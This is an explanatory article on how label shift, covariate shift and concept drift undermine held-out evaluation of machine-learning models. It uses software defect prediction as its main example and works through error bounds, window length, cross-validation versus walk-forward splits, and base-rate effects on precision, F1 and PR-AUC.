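# How changes in labelled data over time affect the validity of model evaluation

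## What does it mean for labelled data to change over time?

Software defect prediction uses machine learning to estimate where a program's bugs are. When a developer submits a change to the code, a model trained on the project's past changes gives it a risk score, and reviewers look most closely at the changes with high scores. Before anyone relies on such a model, its builders test it on labelled past changes that they kept out of its training, and they use the result to predict how well it will flag future defective changes. This prediction assumes that future changes will resemble those in the test. If developers start to write larger changes, fewer faulty ones, or new kinds of faulty ones, the test result may be a poor predictor of the model's future performance even if it was calculated correctly. The same problem affects malware detectors, diagnostic models, and any other model that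 learns from labelled examples and is then used on data that arrive later.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a production incident, and the company uses it, along with several other checks, to decide which changes go live without a human reviewer. Among changes from approved AI workflows, the half with the lowest predicted risk can pass the risk check; for human authors, the default is the lowest 5%. Over one year, the lines of code per human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9%. A test score from the start of that year would therefore be based on much smaller changes, on average, than those the model was used on at the end.

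### How defect prediction works

In 2013 Kamei, Shihab and colleagues set out the version of defect prediction that most later work follows, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. They took more than 250,000 changes from eleven projects and described each by 14 features, such as the number of files it touched, the lines it added, whether it fixed an earlier bug, and how experienced its author was. A logistic regression turned the features into a probability of a defect. The labels are harder to get, because nobody knows at the time that a change is faulty. For most of the projects, the researchers used the SZZ algorithm, which finds a change that fixed a bug, looks up which lines the fix altered, and labels as defective the earlier change that last touched those lines.

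This is just-in-time, or commit-level, prediction (a commit is one recorded change to the code). The older method, file-level prediction, estimates which files or modules of a release contain defects. Kamei and colleagues illustrate the drawback of file-level prediction with an example in which a developer, Bob, edits a file, and a year later a manager, Alice, learns that the file is risky. By then she can no longer tell whose edit made it risky. A commit-level warning would have reached Bob while he still remembered what he was doing.

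The label is therefore a reconstruction, and it can be wrong. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran four SZZ tools on artificial project histories. None of the tools identified the bug-introducing commit in any of the 14 cases where the fix only added code. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) cite a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of bug-introducing commits had no files in common with their fixes. For security flaws, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that the choice of labelling method can substantially alter the training data and therefore a model's measured performance. Labelled data can thus change between two periods because someone changed the labelling, even if developers write code the same way as before.

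### Label shift, covariate shift and concept drift

Write x for the features of an example and y for its label, with y = 1 for defective and y = 0 for clean. The joint distribution P_t(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label at time t. If it is the same at all times, the data are stationary. If it changes in any way, they have drifted. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

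P_t(x, y) = P_t(y|x) · P_t(x) = P_t(x|y) · P_t(y)

The first way starts with the features of code changes, P(x), and then considers how likely a change with given features is to be defective, P(y|x). The second starts with the base rate, P(y=1), which is the share of changes that are defective, and then considers what defective and clean changes each look like, P(x|y). In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) base the choice on the direction of cause. The first way suits problems where the features determine the label, and the second suits problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Defect prediction looks more like the first, since the size of a change and the experience of its author are settled before anyone sees a bug.

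Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. The growth in change size at Meta is an example if a change of a given size, with its other features equal, is as risky as before.

Under label shift, the base rate changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. *Preserving Order of Data When Validating Defect Prediction Models*, by Falessi, Narayan and colleagues, compared the earlier and later releases of 15 projects. The share of defective modules fell from 27% to 7% in JEdit, a text editor, and rose from 29% to 92% in Log4J, a logging library. These large changes in base rate are label shift in the strict sense only if defective modules had similar features in the earlier and later releases, and clean modules did too. Defect counts cannot establish whether this was so.

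Concept drift is a change in the relation between features and label. *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2018) studied 37,524 changes in two fast-moving systems, Qt and OpenStack, and found that the weight of properties such as size and experience in its models fluctuated from one period to the next. A large change by a newcomer might be a strong sign of a bug one year and a weak one the next.

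These definitions look cleaner than they are, because a change of base rate also changes P(y|x). Bayes' rule shows how:

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The left side is the odds that an example with features x is defective. The first factor on the right measures how much more common those features are among defective examples than among clean ones, and the second is the overall odds of a defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of defective modules and 20% of clean ones are large in both halves of the JEdit project, so the first factor is 3 in both. At JEdit's first base rate, 27%, a large module has a 53% chance of being defective, and at its second, 7%, the chance is 18%. The share of large modules also falls, from 31% to 23%. An analyst who looked only at P(y|x) would report a new relation between size and defects, and one who looked only at P(x)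 would report a change in the inputs, though the only underlying change is that defects became rarer. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives a medical example in which a patient with given symptoms becomes more likely to have pneumonia when flu season starts, while the way pneumonia produces symptoms hardly changes.

Label shift can be distinguished from concept drift by its effect on the odds of a defect. It multiplies them by the same factor at every x, which is the new overall odds divided by the old (about one fifth in JEdit). For evaluation, it is useful to define concept drift as a change in P(y|x) that this factor does not account for, such as when large code changes become safer but small ones do not.

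Label shift and covariate shift can also coincide. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, if the features fully determine the label, so that P(y|x) is always 0 or 1, a change in the base rate leaves P(y|x) unchanged and meets both definitions. In defect prediction, the features are far from fully determining the label.

The category can depend on what the data set records. Suppose that coding agents write larger commits than people do, but that a large commit from an agent is less risky than a large commit from a person. As agents take over more of the work, the average risk of a large commit then falls, although neither people nor agents have changed their habits. In a data set that omits the author's type, this is concept drift. In one that includes it, this is covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept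 Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call this confounder drift, a change in the distribution of a variable that influences both the features and the label. They stress that very different causes can change P(x, y) in similar ways. Some evidence points in the direction of the supposition, but it is thin. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found more than 100 added lines in 34% of a sample of commits by the agent OpenHands, against 24% of human commits in the same projects, and a revert rate for the agent Claude Code 32% below the human one. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly fewer bug-inducing commits in the agents' contributions than in the human ones. However, the size comparison rests on 99 commits and concerns a different agent from the revert rate, and a revert is only a rough sign of a defect.

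### The words, and the pace of change

The meaning of "concept drift" varies between papers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, and Barboza and colleagues note that most definitions do. Authors who use this broad definition often call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. Others use "concept drift" only for a change in P(y|x); the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists both uses. In defect prediction, *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) starts from the broad definition but illustrates it with the chance that one defective change follows another, while *IRJIT* (2022) uses the term for the decline in a model's performance, which is a symptom of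 drift. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, among other names, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). Below, "drift" means any change in P(x, y), and "concept drift" means only a change in P(y|x) beyond what a new base rate alone produces.

Drift also varies in pace. Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another at a single moment, as when a company gives all its developers a coding agent on the same day. In gradual drift, examples come from both the old and new distributions for a while, with a growing share from the new one, as when developers adopt the agent one by one. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as the rush before each release might. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) would not count a fully predictable cycle, such as hotter summers and cooler winters, as drift, because it treats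 the cycle as part of the concept.

### Scores

A classifier that flags some examples and passes others can be right in two ways and wrong in two, and the table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. Kamei and colleagues work out what their averages mean for a day in an open-source project. Developers make 9.4 changes, of which 1.9 are defective, and the model flags 3.4. The full matrix follows from those figures:

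| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 1.3 true positives | 0.6 false negatives |
| Clean | 2.1 false positives | 5.4 true negatives |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of defective changes that the model flags, here 1.3 of 1.9, or 67% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The false positive rate is the share of clean changes that it flags, here 2.1 of 7.5, or 28%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective, here 37%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.48. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many changes are defective.

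All four scores depend on the threshold above which the model flags a change, which Kamei and colleagues set at a probability of 0.5. ROC AUC avoids that choice by measuring the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a random defective change above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall and, like precision, depends on the base rate.

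If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the changes to which it assigns a defect probability of 0.3 turn out to be defective. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), is sensitive to calibration errors. A model can rank changes well and still be badly calibrated. For example, Kamei and colleagues randomly deleted clean changes from the training data until the two classes were equal in number but left the test data unchanged, which created a label shift between the two. A model trained this way learns probabilities suited to a project in which half of all changes are defective.

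### Two ways to split a project's history

Computing each of these scores requires test data, and there are two common ways to choose the data. Falessi and colleagues give the example of a project with five releases.

In random cross-validation, the evaluator pools the modules from all five releases, shuffles them and splits them into, say, five equal folds. The evaluator trains the model on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeats this until every fold has served once as the test set, then averages the five scores. Because the shuffle ignores dates, a model tested on modules from release 2 has already trained on modules from release 5. This is time travel, meaning that the model uses information that did not exist at the time of prediction. Some evaluators also stratify the folds, giving every fold the same share of defective modules, so the base rate cannot differ between training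 and test.

Walk-forward evaluation keeps the releases in order. With five releases, it takes four runs. The model trains on release 1 and is tested on release 2, then trains on releases 1 and 2 and is tested on release 3, and so on up to release 5. Suppose releases 4 and 5 have far fewer defects than the first three. A team predicting defects in release 4 would have had only the first three releases to learn from, and walk-forward evaluation limits the model to the same data. Random folds mix the releases, so the training data would include examples from releases 4 and 5 and reveal the lower defect rate before the model is tested.

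Falessi and colleagues argue that random splitting estimates how a technique would do on data similar to those already in hand, such as those of a similar project, while walk-forward evaluation measures how much it would have helped this project if the team had used it as the releases came out. They do not conclude that either method is always better. The distinction matters less when the data are stationary. When the data drift, the two methods can give different numbers for the same model, and both numbers can be correct because they measure different things. Meta's engineers, deciding whether to let a risk model approve changes, need a number for the changes that people and agents will submit in the coming months, whose labels do not exist yet. They therefore need to check which population and period any existing score covers.

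## What does assuming stationarity give an evaluator?

Evaluators usually connect past test data to future examples by assuming that all examples, past and future, are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), held-out examples can stand in for new data only if they are independent of the training examples and come from the same distribution. Stationarity is the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption. Data can be stationary without being independent, and vice versa.

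### What i.i.d. data provide

Take a model whose training is finished. Count its loss on an example as 1 if it classifies the example wrongly and 0 otherwise, so that its error rate is its average loss. With i.i.d. data, every held-out example is a draw from the distribution that future examples will come from. The expected loss on it therefore equals the future error rate, and so does the expected average over any number of such examples. This makes the held-out score unbiased: a particular test may come out too high or too low, but it has no tendency either way. (The argument fails if someone used the test examples to train or choose the model. If a team scores fifty models on one test set and keeps the best, the winning score is partly luck.)

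A score also needs a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one that holds for any model and any distribution, provided the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1. If μ is the true error rate and n the number of test cases, then

P(|score − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ, the risk of error that the evaluator accepts, and solving for ε gives the margin:

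ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. With 2,000 held-out code changes as test cases, the margin is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.03. A model that misclassifies 10% of them has a true error rate between 7% and 13%, at 95% confidence. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible distribution of losses. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) instead uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the losses. For a true error rate of 10%, this narrows the margin from 0.030 to about 0.019.

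The i.i.d. assumption also lets an evaluator pool old and new data. A team that collects 500 labels a month needs four months to reach 2,000. If the data are i.i.d., a label from last year is as useful as one from last week, so the team can use all 6,000 labels from the past year and reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.018.

Finally, the evaluator may shuffle the data. The order of i.i.d. examples carries no information, so random cross-validation is legitimate. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that if an evaluator trains only on data older than the test data, the share of the history in the smallest training set and the share that the tests cover cannot add up to more than 100%. For example, if the earliest test example lies 80% of the way through the project's history, the run that tests it can train on at most the first 80%, and all the testing takes place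 in the last 20%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% in each run and tests on 100% overall, which is possible only because it trains on data from after the test period. With i.i.d. data this does no harm. An evaluator who cannot shuffle has to accept either fewer test cases, and so a wider margin of error, or smaller training sets. Smaller training sets usually make the score too pessimistic about the final model, which will train on everything.

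### The term that more data cannot shrink

Now let the distribution change from month to month, but keep the examples independent. The evaluator averages a fixed model's losses over the last w months and wants to know its error rate next month, μ_next. Write μ_past for the average of the model's true error rates in those w months. The triangle inequality then gives

|score − μ_next| ≤ |score − μ_past| + |μ_past − μ_next|

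The term |score − μ_past| is sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence but not identical distributions, so it still bounds this term, and more labels shrink it. The term |μ_past − μ_next| is the distance between the past and the target. It does not depend on sample size, so a million more labels from last year would determine last year's error rate almost exactly without reducing this distance.

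An interval that an evaluator computes as though the data were stationary is therefore valid for the average error rate over the past w months. Assuming stationarity lets the evaluator also use it as an interval for next month's error rate.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, prove a more general version, which also covers a learner that uses the same T examples to choose a model from some class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

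future error ≤ average past loss + 2R + average discrepancy + M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2T)

Here M is the largest possible loss, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its models can fit random noise. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in error that any model in the class has between them. The bound averages the discrepancy between each past distribution and the target. For a single fixed model, R is zero and the discrepancy is the change in that model's error rate, so the bound reduces to a one-sided form of the two-term bound above. Mohri and Muñoz Medina stress that one should not expect such bounds to converge to zero as the sample grows.

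The choice of discrepancy matters for evaluation. Earlier theory measured drift by the L1 distance between distributions, which adds up all the differences in probability, whether or not they affect the model. Suppose a project doubles its number of commits to documentation, and a defect model handles these exactly as well as other commits. The L1 distance may be large, but the model's error rate hasn't changed, so the old score is still right. An evaluator interested in one error rate only needs to account for drift that changes it.

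### How far back should the test data go?

Using old labels thus reduces one kind of error but may increase another. To see how the two balance, suppose the team has 500 labels a month and somehow knows that the model's error rate changes by at most 0.01 from one month to the next.

With w months of labels, n is 500w, and the Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence is 0.0607/√w. As for drift, the most recent month in the window is one step from the target and can differ from it by 0.01, the month before by 0.02, and the oldest by 0.01w. The average of these is 0.01(w + 1)/2. The whole bound is therefore

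0.0607/√w + 0.01(w + 1)/2

| Months of labels | Sampling error | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.083 |

The total is smallest at three months and almost as small at four. Twelve months of labels give a worse guarantee than one month, even though they contain twelve times as many test cases. An evaluator who pooled the year and assumed stationarity would report a margin of 0.018, but the true error rate could be more than four times that far from the score.

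Han and colleagues show that if the error rate moves by at most Δ per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). No method can improve on this rate in general. In the example, if drift were eight times slower, the best window would be about four times longer, roughly thirteen months, and the error bound would fall by about half, to 0.026. Because the error falls much more slowly than the drift, even slight drift makes an evaluator's estimate considerably less precise.

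These figures describe the worst case, in which the error rate moves by the full 0.01 every month, always in the same direction. If the rate rose and fell instead, the changes would partly cancel out, and a longer window would do better than the table suggests. The pace of drift matters too. In an image-classification test, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. That test concerned a monitor that raises alarms, not a one-off evaluation, but the reason is presumably the same: an abrupt change makes all earlier data misleading, while gradual drift makes old data misleading only slowly.

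The example's weak point is the figure of 0.01, which the team could hardly get from its own labels. One month's error rate has a margin of 0.061, so a movement of 0.01 between two months would be too small to detect. Earlier theoretical methods had a similar problem, because they needed either a known limit on drift or several examples from each of the changing distributions, according to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm uses the data to choose the number of recent examples, without estimating the drift, and its guarantee is within a constant factor of the one available to a learner that knows the best window. If there was no drift, the algorithm loses almost nothing. Han and colleagues similarly use an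 adaptive rolling window to score a fixed model.

However, both methods target the distribution at the time of the latest data, so the team cannot use either to predict how much the error rate will change between the latest labelled month and the next one.

### Why some assumption about the future is unavoidable

No estimation method could close that last gap, because the same history can lead to different error rates. After identical histories, down to the last label, a model's error rate next month could be 10%, or it could be 50% because the project's developers switch to an unfamiliar framework. An estimate made now can use only that history, so it must be the same in both cases. An estimate of 10% would be wrong by 40 percentage points if the developers switch. An estimate of 30% would be wrong by 20 points in either case, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

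If the two possible error rates differ by Δ, every method can be wrong by at least Δ/2. With no assumptions, the next error rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so no method can guarantee being wrong by less than 0.5. Always guessing 0.5 matches that guarantee without any data. Seeing the features of next month's changes in advance would not help, because the two worlds could have the same features and differ only in which changes turn out to be defective.

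Li applies the same reasoning to gaps in a past record. Suppose an evaluation tests a model on a share β of some period, and two processes look the same in that share but differ in error rate by Δ in the rest. Any estimate of the average error over the whole period that uses only the recorded test losses can then be wrong by at least (1 − β)Δ/2. If the test covers the last 20% of a history and the error rates could differ by 0.2 in the other 80%, this bound is 0.08, and more test cases from the same 20% would not reduce it.

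An evaluator therefore has to assume some link between past and future, but it can be much weaker than stationarity. One option is bounded drift, the assumption behind the window example, which allows any kind of change as long as it is slow. The guarantee weakens with each month the evaluator looks ahead. In the example, a three-month window gives a bound of 0.055 for next month but 0.105 for six months from now, because the target month is five steps further from every month in the window.

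Under label shift, the base rate of defects can change by any amount, but the distribution of features within defective and clean code changes stays the same. A fixed model then flags the same share of each class as before. Kamei and colleagues' defect model missed 33% of defective changes and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. Its overall error rate is a weighted average of those two figures, so under label shift it stays between 28% and 33%, whatever the base rate. An evaluator who wants a single figure can estimate the new base rate from unlabelled examples.

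Under covariate shift, the mix of changes varies but the risk of each kind stays fixed. The model's error rate on each kind then also stays the same, so the evaluator can reweight old test cases to match the new mix. In an invented example, a model errs on 30% of large changes and 10% of small ones. If 20% of the test cases were large, its measured error rate was 14%. If 40% of next month's changes are large, its error rate will be 18%, and the team can calculate this once it sees the changes, long before it learns which are defective. The method requires old test cases of every kind that will occur, so it won't work if coding agents start to submit a type of change that the old test set did not contain.

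Recent papers propose other links between past and future data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats the shifts between periods as random. It weights each past period by balancing how few examples the period contains against how far its distribution may have shifted. This suits the common case in which the latest period is the most relevant but has little data. If future shifts are random in the same way as past ones, the differences among past periods also indicate how much the next one will differ. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) achieves optimal error rates by replacing the explicit window with wavelet denoising, which separates a changing signal from noise at several time scales at once. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) looks for the longest window in which shift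 remains negligible.

These methods make better use of past data, but the two-worlds argument applies to all of them. Although data can refute an assumption about how the distribution has behaved so far, they cannot confirm that it will behave the same way next month. An evaluator who assumes it will has to defend that assumption with knowledge of the project, such as whether a new tool or labelling procedure is coming.

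### Dependence is a separate problem

The discussion so far has assumed that examples are independent. In practice they often are not, and evaluators easily confuse the effects of dependence with those of drift. Li points out that independent data can drift, for example when each month's examples are drawn independently but from a new distribution. Stationary data can also be dependent. If developers often spread one piece of work over several commits, neighbouring commits will resemble each other, even if the overall mix of commits never changes.

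Dependence between test examples widens the margin of error. Suppose 2,000 test commits come in 500 groups of four, and the model always gets all four commits in a group right or all four wrong. The test then contains only 500 independent results, and the Hoeffding margin is 0.061 instead of 0.030.

A random split can also overstate a model's performance, because near-duplicates fall on both sides of the split. Li demonstrates this on a simulated series of 3,000 time steps, each with an independent random return. The label of a step is the sum of the next 20 returns, and its features are smoothed averages of past returns. For each test step, the model finds the training step with the most similar features and copies its label. Past returns carry no information about later ones, so the correlation between predictions and labels should be zero, but random five-fold cross-validation gave 0.318.

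This happens without any drift in the data, because two neighbouring steps share 19 of the 20 returns in their labels and have almost the same smoothed averages. After a random shuffle, most test steps have a close neighbour in the training data, and the model copies an answer that is nearly right. When Li used contiguous folds instead, each covering an unbroken fifth of the series, the correlation fell to 0.004. Both versions train on the same amount of data from after the test steps, so the difference comes from how close the training steps are to the test steps. When Li removed every training step within two steps of the test step, the correlation was 0.134, and when he removed every one within ten steps, it was 0.012.

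Experiments on more ordinary forecasting tasks suggest that random cross-validation does not fail on every time series. In 2012 Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared several evaluation procedures on 80 artificial and 29 real series. They withheld the last fifth of each series and used each procedure on the rest to estimate the error of four kinds of model. They divided the error on the withheld part by the estimate. If random cross-validation underestimated the models' error, these ratios would be systematically above 1. *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (Bergmeir, 2013) reports that they were not, and that the cross-validation estimates were less scattered than those from a single test block at the end. Bergmeir and Benítez nevertheless recommended contiguous folds, which use all the data and largely avoid the theoretical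 problem. They had left out real series that failed a test for stationarity, so their result is about dependence and does not extend to drift.

A later theorem helps reconcile this with Li's simulation. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that standard cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own earlier values, if the models' errors are uncorrelated. Once a model has captured everything that links a value to its neighbours, what remains is new noise at each step, which neighbours in the training data don't help predict. In Li's data the labels overlap, so neighbours share most of their noise, and a model that copies its nearest neighbour is ideally suited to exploit this. Defect prediction is probably closer to Li's case when several commits contribute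 to one bug, since their labels are then correlated.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compares eleven procedures for estimating a model's error on 62 real series, which a statistical test split into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary ones. Each procedure estimated the error from the first 70% of a series, and the paper compares that estimate with the error on the remaining 30%. Random cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary series but was among the worst on the non-stationary ones, where the best procedures trained on an earlier stretch and tested on a later one. Drift is a likelier reason for this reversal than dependence between neighbouring values, which is usually present in both groups. Over all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while testing on later data tended to overestimate it. The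 tasks were numerical forecasts, and the ranks don't show how large the differences were.

Dependence and drift also need different remedies. An evaluator can deal with dependence by leaving a gap between training and test data long enough for the resemblance between them to fade. In Li's simulation, contiguous folds with a gap of 20 steps on each side brought the correlation to 0.000. A gap of any width does not correct for drift, because a model that trains on later releases still learns their defect rate in advance.

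## How does a changed base rate alter the scores of an unchanged classifier?

Under pure label shift, a fixed model with a fixed threshold keeps the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Many of its other scores change because they also depend on the proportion of each class in the test set.

### One classifier at three base rates

Write π for the base rate. A share π·TPR of all examples are defective and flagged, and a share (1 − π)·FPR are clean and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

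precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Accuracy, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly, is π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR). Take a model that flags 80% of defective code changes and 10% of clean ones:

| Base rate | True alarms per 1,000 changes | False alarms per 1,000 changes | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
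| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.895 |

When defective changes become rarer, accuracy rises while precision falls. The model classifies 90% of clean changes correctly but only 80% of defective ones, so its accuracy improves as the share of clean changes in the test set grows. Reviewers look at the changes the model flags, and the share of these that are defective (the precision) falls from eight in nine at a base rate of 50% to fewer than one in three at 5%. A team that tracked only one of these scores would think the model had improved or deteriorated, although its error rate on each kind of change stayed the same.

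High accuracy is also easy to reach when defects are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a rule that flags nothing is right 95% of the time, and it is more accurate than this model at any base rate below 11%. If the base rate fell from 27% to 7%, as it did in JEdit, the model's precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.38.

### Which scores move

ROC AUC stays the same under pure label shift, because it compares a random defective change with a random clean one, regardless of how many there are of each. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of clean changes that the model passes, also stays the same. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found that 11 of 22 metrics calculated from the confusion matrix vary when only the base rate changes. These include precision, F1, accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Many researchers prefer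 MCC, the correlation between predicted and actual labels, for data with a rare class, but for the model in the table it falls from 0.70 at a base rate of 50% to 0.45 at 5%.

PR-AUC also changes with the base rate. Baygin and colleagues scored 100 positive and 100 negative examples, then copied each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. ROC AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a common way to calculate PR-AUC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. It would probably have fallen further with 9,900 different negatives, because copies add no new high-scoring ones.

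A change in the base rate can make a score harder to measure even if the score's true value stays the same. If 5% of 2,000 test cases are defective, only 100 cases are available to estimate the TPR, and the Hoeffding margin on that estimate is 0.14.

The classifier becomes miscalibrated because label shift multiplies the odds of a defect by the same factor for every change, while the classifier's predicted probabilities stay the same. Suppose it is well calibrated at a base rate of 20%, and the rate falls to 5%. The odds fall to 0.21 times their old value, so only about 8% of the changes given a probability of 30% are now defective.

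### Thresholds and rankings

The best threshold moves for the same reason. If a missed defect and a false alarm are equally harmful, a team should flag a change when its true probability of a defect exceeds 50%. For the model calibrated at a 20% base rate, that corresponds to a score above 0.50 at first, but above 0.83 once the base rate has fallen to 5%.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. If a lower base rate reduces that maximum from 0.8 to 0.4, the best threshold on recalibrated probabilities falls from 0.4 to 0.2. They also show that a model with no information maximises F1 by flagging every case. Its F1 is then 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate, which gives 0.67 at a base rate of 50% and 0.10 at 5%. An F1 of 0.6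 is therefore worse than an uninformative model can achieve at a 50% base rate, but may be a good result at 5%.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical imaging tasks. They developed neural networks using a balanced test set, then drew further test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Because all the sets came from the same held-out images, the experiment is close to pure label shift. Calibration generally worsened as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best. F1 differed from its value on the balanced set by as much as 0.46.

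A fixed threshold can also make one method look better than another. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a diabetes prediction test in which positive cases were more common in the target population than in the training population. With the threshold at 0.5, a new method appeared to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1. The advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was tuned on the training population.

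Even when both thresholds stay put, two models can swap places. Compare the model in the table with a more cautious one that flags 60% of defective changes and 2% of clean ones:

| Base rate | F1, model in the first table | F1, cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The order reverses at a base rate of about 18%. The cautious model misses many defects but raises far fewer false alarms, so it wins only when defects are rarer than that. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that the order can also reverse on PR-AUC, which may be more surprising, since PR-AUC covers all thresholds. They warn that a researcher could pick the base rate at which a favoured method wins.

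### A million commits from FFmpeg and Linux

A test set's composition can matter far more than these examples suggest. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a commit introduces a vulnerability. Earlier work had usually tested such models only on commits that introduced a vulnerability (the positives) and commits that fixed one (the negatives). In use, a model has to score every commit, and most commits do neither.

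The researchers collected 1,081,882 commits from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. They traced known fixes from vulnerability records and hand-labelled data sets back to the commits that introduced the flaws, and treated all other commits as neutral. They split the data by date and tested on the newest commits. The eight techniques ranged from a logistic regression on one feature, the number of added lines, to neural networks that used the code and the commit message. One technique required too much computation to run on Linux, so the Linux averages cover seven.

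Without neutral commits, the Linux data contained 0.88 safe commits for every vulnerable one, and the average PR-AUC was 0.805. With neutral commits included, the ratio was about 1:217 and the average PR-AUC was 0.016. On FFmpeg, the ratio went from 1:0.89 to 1:17, and the average PR-AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.091.

The researchers got these lower figures after retraining the models on all kinds of commit. When they tested the original, unchanged models, the Linux average was almost the same, at 0.017.

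Interpreting a PR-AUC requires knowing the score of random guessing, which equals the base rate, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. The Linux test period contained 922 vulnerable commits and 1,691 fixes, so guessing would score 0.35 in the restricted test and 0.006 among all of the roughly 158,000 test commits.

| Linux test | PR-AUC of guessing | Average PR-AUC | Average ROC AUC |
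|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing and fixing commits only | 0.35 | 0.805 | 0.853 |
| All commits, original models | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.681 |
| All commits, retrained models | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.641 |

On the full test, the models still did almost three times as well as guessing on average, but that is far from useful to a reviewer. The two retrained neural networks, DeepJIT and JITFine, scored 0.005, no better than guessing.

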